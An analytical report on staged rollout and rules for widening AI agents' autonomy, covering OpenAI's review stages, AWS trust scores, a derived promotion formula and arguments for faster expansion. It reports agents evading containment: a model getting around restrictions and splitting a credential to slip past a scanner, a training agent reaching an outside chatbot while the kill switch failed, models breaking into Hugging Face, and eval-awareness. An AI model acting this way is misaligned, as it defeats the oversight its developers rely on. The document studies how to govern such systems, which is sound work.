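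Developers usually run today's commercial AI agents on their own servers, which lets them monitor use and switch features off. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, first to US subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and later more widely. Anthropic began testing a browser agent with 1,000 subscribers that August and had extended it to all paying subscribers by December.

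A pilot of 1,000 people can reveal common mistakes but may not attract any attackers, so Anthropic had also tested its browser agent with its own prompt injection attacks. These succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% of the time with them.

Anthropic also expanded auto mode in steps, first as an option and later as the default. The dangerous commands that auto mode missed in Anthropic's experiment can be counted, as engine shutdowns can, but nobody has established how often a missed command leads to serious harm. Developers replace their models every few months, so evidence goes out of date much faster than it does for engines.

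Release stages also cannot protect anyone from failures before release, such as the intrusions during Anthropic's security tests.

### Why some rollouts contained failures

Successful canaries rarely become public, and nobody assigned these industries their methods at random, so the comparison can only suggest which features matter.

Early warnings matter less when an organisation can quickly undo the harm. If a canary release makes a few web pages fail to load, engineers can restore the old version and most users lose only a little time. Nobody can undo an air crash, so aviation regulators relied on investigating the frequent shutdowns of single engines before both engines failed. CrowdStrike had no comparable warning and no quick way to repair the crashed computers. With medicines, some injuries are permanent and warnings are often hard to recognise, which helps explain why monitoring finds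 some problems only after patients have suffered them.

Whether a stage is large enough depends on the failure it should detect. A few computers would have been enough to reveal the fault in CrowdStrike's update, while Google's regional rollout could have continued for a year without triggering the fault in its software. California's permit stages for driverless cars require too few miles to measure rare crashes, and those miles may include few of the situations that cause them.

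There is less direct evidence that setting a rule beforehand makes a rollout safer, because aviation and medicine both had written rules and still missed some dangers. Such a rule helps most clearly when earlier successes tempt people to skip a step. If CrowdStrike had required every update to go through a canary release, its staff could not have treated previous successful deployments as a reason to release the July update everywhere at once.

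The right kind of rollout for AI agents probably depends on the task. A company can often reverse an agent's code changes before they reach customers, so a canary release and a quick rollback may be enough. If the agent sends payments, the company needs a warning sign closer to aviation's engine shutdowns. This would be a minor failure that happens often enough to count, has a known connection to the serious failure, and leads the company to tighten limits before it loses the money.

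## Rules for widening the autonomy of frontier agents

Several organisations have published conditions for giving AI agents more autonomy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the stages its models pass through before release. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* offers Amazon's cloud customers a scoring system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates from an outside body. Anthropic's scaling policy sets safeguards according to what a model can do, and the White House accord commits six companies to outside audits.

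| Scheme | Can a good record alone widen autonomy? | What takes autonomy back? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stages | No, the model and its safeguards must also pass a review | A breach of containment, or evidence that falls short of the standard |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No, the safeguards depend on the model's capabilities | Greater capability brings stricter safeguards, and incidents have led to suspensions |
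| AWS's tiers | Largely yes, after a window of 50 actions | A low safety score or a detected attack |
| Autonomy certificates (a proposal) | No, an outside body has to test the agent | Any change to the agent or its operating domain |
| White House accord | The reported terms set no condition | The reported terms set no condition |

### OpenAI's stages and pauses

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Staff use is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source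 code. Before allowing it, OpenAI replays records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves. Before a public release, it also reviews the alerts from staff use.

Impressive performance can lead to stricter rules. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy uses capability thresholds similarly.

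The reviews still leave room for judgement. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI would like to base such decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

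It is easier to judge how OpenAI has taken autonomy back, because the company has published some details. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff gave the model limited, monitored access to their systems, and it got around restrictions in ways OpenAI had not tested for. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

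OpenAI then restored limited access. After several weeks without a serious breach, the company was adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often. This could be a sensible way to reduce false alarms, or an early case of a developer loosening supervision after good early performance. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous actions the monitor missed before and after the adjustments.

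The second withdrawal followed an event that did little harm. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI also decided not to restart the affected training run, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

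NASA, by contrast, came to accept early O-ring damage because the shuttles returned safely. However, OpenAI made this decision soon after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, when many people were watching, so it doesn't show how the company would treat a minor breach under less scrutiny.

The slow shutdown shows that having a demotion rule is different from being able to carry it out. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that staff should pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the September alert was top-priority, the job ran about five times as long as the rule allowed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

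OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and also stops the output if the system itself breaks down (OpenAI's *Control Room*). The 35 seconds don't include the time somebody takes to decide to stop the model. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take about 900 actions in two and a half hours, but only three or four in 35 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 agents working together, as in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, would still take about 35,000 actions in 35 seconds.

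### Scores, certificates and audits

AWS comes closest to widening an agent's autonomy on the basis of a good record alone. Its system gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, based on the agent's last 50 actions. A new agent can only read and list information. As its score rises, it can write data under supervision, then make changes while people review anomalies, and finally act with full access and be checked only afterwards. To enter a tier, an agent must stay five points above the tier's lower limit throughout the 50-action window. It loses the tier at once if its safety score falls too low or the software detects an attack.

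Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense when wrongly trusting an agent does more harm than wrongly restricting it. But a 50-action window is likely to expose only frequent failures. An agent that fails on average once in 20 actions has an 8% chance of completing the window without a failure, while one that fails once in 1,000 has a 95% chance. The score also doesn't directly account for how much harm a failure could do at the next tier.

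Another weakness is that the scores depend partly on human operators, whose attention may be fading. An agent could gain autonomy because its operators had stopped reading its proposals. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70, but if they approve everything by habit, that limit disappears. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, the limit would be 97 and would hardly matter.

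Some of AWS's safeguards don't depend on reviewers. Every change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools triggers new tests, and one unauthorised action in an adversarial test blocks the new version. Controls outside the agent's own software enforce the tiers. AWS describes how to build all this but gives no data on whether it prevents failures.

Under the certificate proposal, a developer would submit its agent and an "autonomy case" to an outside body, such as a government agency or non-profit. That body would test the agent privately and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate in one configuration and one environment. A new tool or setting would require renewal, though minor changes could go through faster.

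The certificate would show that an agent consults people as often as its developer claims, but not that this is enough to make it safe, since the people may approve whatever they see. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that an agent that fails a dangerous task alone in a capability test, but succeeds after one click of approval, is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

Under the White House accord, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules for giving agents more autonomy, but only if those rules are written down and specific enough to identify violations. OpenAI has invited assessors from four outside research groups to work inside the company and examine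 its models, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

### Deriving a promotion rule

None of these schemes links the size of the next stage to the harm that a failure could do. A simple rule can be derived from the identity for expected harm and the rule of three:

1. After n tasks without a failure, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 3/n.
2. At that rate, a next stage of N tasks would contain N × 3/n failures.
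3. If supervisors miss a share u of the failures and each missed failure costs L, the expected harm is N × (3/n) × u × L.
4. Setting this equal to B, the most harm the company will tolerate in the next stage, and solving for N gives the limit:

N = B × n / (3 × u × L)

Here n counts only tasks since the last material change to the agent, its tools or its operating domain. A failure still counts if a supervisor caught it. B should include harm to other people, or the company will expand too far even if it follows the rule exactly.

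Suppose B is $30,000, supervisors miss half of all failures, and each missed failure costs $10,000. The company can then tolerate six failures in the next stage, of which it expects to miss three. The formula gives N = 2n, so each stage may have twice as many tasks as the whole record so far. A clean pilot of 1,000 tasks allows 2,000 more. If those are clean too, the record is 3,000 tasks and the next stage may have 6,000. If every stage is clean, the fourth after the pilot may have 54,000 tasks, slightly more than the expansion in the first worked example.

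The rule also requires a company that reviews less to expand more slowly, which works against risk compensation. If supervisors missed only 10% of failures, the next stage could be ten times the record instead of twice. The rule has this effect only if the company measures u regularly.

Few agents will complete tens of thousands of tasks without failing, so the rule has to allow for failures. The company can replace the 3 with a larger number that gives the same 95% confidence:

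| Failures in the record | Number that replaces 3 | Largest next stage if L = $10,000 | Largest next stage if L = $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2 times the record | 2% of the record |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.3 times | 1.3% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.8 times | 0.8% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.35 times | 0.35% |

One failure slows expansion without sending the agent back to the beginning, so bad luck doesn't hold a good system back too much. But if a failure reveals a danger nobody had considered, the company's estimate of L is probably wrong, and the company should stop to find out why, as aviation regulators did with cracked engine blades.

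The right-hand column shows why a clean record can't justify much expansion when a failure would be very costly. At $1 million per failure, a clean record of 1,000 tasks permits only 20 more. At that rate, the record would take 35 stages to double. A company that expanded faster would need some other reason to believe the agent was safe.

These limits also depend on the assumptions behind the rule of three, including that the record contains every failure.

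### What can justify expansion when failures are severe

The company can reduce the harm from a single failure. Suppose an agent that pays invoices could lose $1 million through one mistake. If its bank account can release no more than $10,000 before a person checks the payments, L falls to $10,000 and the next stage may again be twice the record. The limit has to apply to the total, since an agent could otherwise make many small payments. Similarly, when a scanner blocked a login credential, OpenAI's long-running model split the credential into two pieces and put them back together later.

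Making actions reversible also limits the harm from an agent's mistakes. If a database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the company loses only the time it takes to restore them after a wrongful deletion, provided somebody notices in time and the agent can't delete the backup. Emails to customers and stolen data are harder to take back, so a company can reasonably let an agent edit files freely and still require approval before it sends anything.

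Hard limits on access need testing too, because capable agents can find ways around them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut the number of outside connections from its training environment, keeping a few for purposes such as logging. It then had its own agents attack the remaining services. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) reports that the agents found flaws in nearly all of them that gave some limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline. Anthropic went further in one respect in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those meant to use real websites.

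Deliberate tests can provide evidence about rare dangers much faster than ordinary use. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 tasks. A company would need about 10 million ordinary tasks to see it 1,000 times, but testers could create it 1,000 times in a few days. If the agent handled all of these safely, it would probably fail in less than 0.3% of such situations, and thus cause this kind of failure in fewer than about 1 in 3 million tasks overall.

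The test result depends on testers thinking of the right situation and on the agent behaving as it would in real use. An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls "eval-awareness". OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring of real work and with audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

### Measures that make a record more reliable

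The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including validated deployment, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. It notes that the evidence for these principles varies considerably. The evidence also varies considerably for the measures companies could use to avoid being misled by a good record.

The long-running model is a good argument for **restarting the count after an update**. Earlier OpenAI models gave up when they reached the limits of their isolated environment. The new one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted its work on a public website. The older models' clean record had depended partly on their lack of persistence, so it was little evidence of whether the environment could contain a more persistent model.

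Developers who replace models every few months can't build a long record if they fully restart it each time. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a month and gets a new model every three months would never have more than 30,000 tasks in its record, which could show at best that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. For small changes, the company could carry over part of the old record if tests gave it good reason to think the new version was no worse. Zhao and colleagues' calculations show how quickly an old record loses value when that is in doubt.

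Waymo's closed-lane incidents support **approving each operating domain separately**, since the company's surface-street record contained almost no evidence about freeway work zones. OpenAI's models support the same rule. On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious breach since restoring access to its long-running model, but earlier that month other models had broken into Hugging Face from a security test.

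Separate approval also makes evidence accumulate more slowly. A record of 20,000 tasks without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 6,700. If those tasks are spread evenly over ten domains, the bound in each is only about 1 in 670. A company should therefore create separate domains only where the likely failures differ, not for every customer or type of document.

**Planting test failures.** At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. In a 2005 laboratory study in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed why this might help. Volunteers who searched cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted images make targets more common, so screeners should miss fewer real weapons.

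Reviewers of AI agents look for much rarer targets. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, somebody who reviews 100 a day will see one about every 100 working days. Planting one harmless test in every 100 requests would give the reviewer roughly one a day. After about 100 of these tests, the company would also know u, the share of dangerous requests its reviewers miss, to within about ten percentage points.

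No study described here has tested whether planted failures keep the reviewers of AI agents alert. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted failures, or become more suspicious and reject more harmless requests. AWS also plants artificial cases in live traffic, but only to check the agent's response, so these cases would not show whether its human reviewers had become careless.

**Rotating reviewers.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, and Anthropic's experiment suggests this could help, because testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. But they missed most of them even at the start, so rotation could prevent the decline but can't make poor supervision good. It may also remove people just as they are learning how a particular agent fails.

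**Reporting near misses.** Unless teams are protected when they report near misses, a rule that ties an agent's autonomy to its record could discourage reporting, because a team that admits a near miss may lose its agent's autonomy. US aviation offers such protection through a confidential reporting system that began in 1976. NASA receives the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. An AI company could reduce the problem by having a separate group count the failures and by treating a hidden near miss as more serious than a reported one.

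OpenAI now investigates whenever a safeguard fails, whether or not any harm followed, and any employee can propose a case for publication. This should help with the error Dillon and Tinsley found, in which people judge a near miss as a success. It is too early to know how many cases staff will report. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because it could come from more failures or from greater honesty.

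### The case for expanding sooner

Delaying a system also does harm if it would have been better than what people use in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over the long term in every combination of assumptions they tried, in many cases hundreds of thousands more. Human drivers go on having fatal crashes while a country waits, and automated cars can continue to improve once they are in use.

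A similar argument applies to agents. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" implies that people already miss out on useful work by holding agents back. Safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and says that securing its research systems caused great expense and delay. Strict rules can also backfire if people get around them, as most Claude Code users have done with permission requests.

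Some failures appear only in use, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, so a company that never expands will not learn about them.

Delaying a deployment can easily cost more than the harm it avoids. The expanded deployment in the first worked example handles 50,000 tasks a month, with an expected harm of $1 a task. If each task saves the company $5, a six-month delay costs it a net $1.2 million. But if a failure costs $1 million instead of $10,000, expected harm rises to $100 a task, and the same delay avoids a net loss of $28.5 million. Speed is therefore most valuable where failures cost little, and in those cases the promotion rule already allows each stage to be twice the size of the record.

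Kalra and Groves also assume that policymakers know how safe the cars are, but a small safety advantage is very hard to demonstrate. By the method in Kalra's earlier study, a car that is 10% safer than human drivers would need about 22 billion miles for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer at all, while a car that is 75% safer would need only about half a billion. A stricter standard delays the benefits but makes a mistaken approval much less likely. Allowing cars onto the road in stages gets some of the benefit of both policies, because the first stages save some lives and provide the missing evidence.

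Many agents also replace human work that is much less dangerous than driving. If a company waits three months before letting an agent answer customers' emails, its staff keep answering them and the delay causes no deaths. The argument for speed is stronger when an agent helps doctors treat patients or finds security flaws that criminals could exploit. In those cases, a regulator should count the harm from delay as carefully as the harm from failure.

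Anthropic based its claim of an overhang partly on outside tests in which its model completed about half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The tests show that agents can do longer work than most people give them. They give little information about how often agents do something dangerous during that work, and a user may have good reason to interrupt an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic also earns more when people use its agents more, though that doesn't make its claim wrong.

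Expanding autonomy too early can delay its benefits. Cruise's robotaxi service never recovered from one crash and the way the company handled it. California's freeway ban interrupted a service that may be safer than human drivers even with its faults. A company that wants its agents widely used therefore has a commercial reason to limit the harm from early failures, although it may not have time to do so if competitors expand faster.
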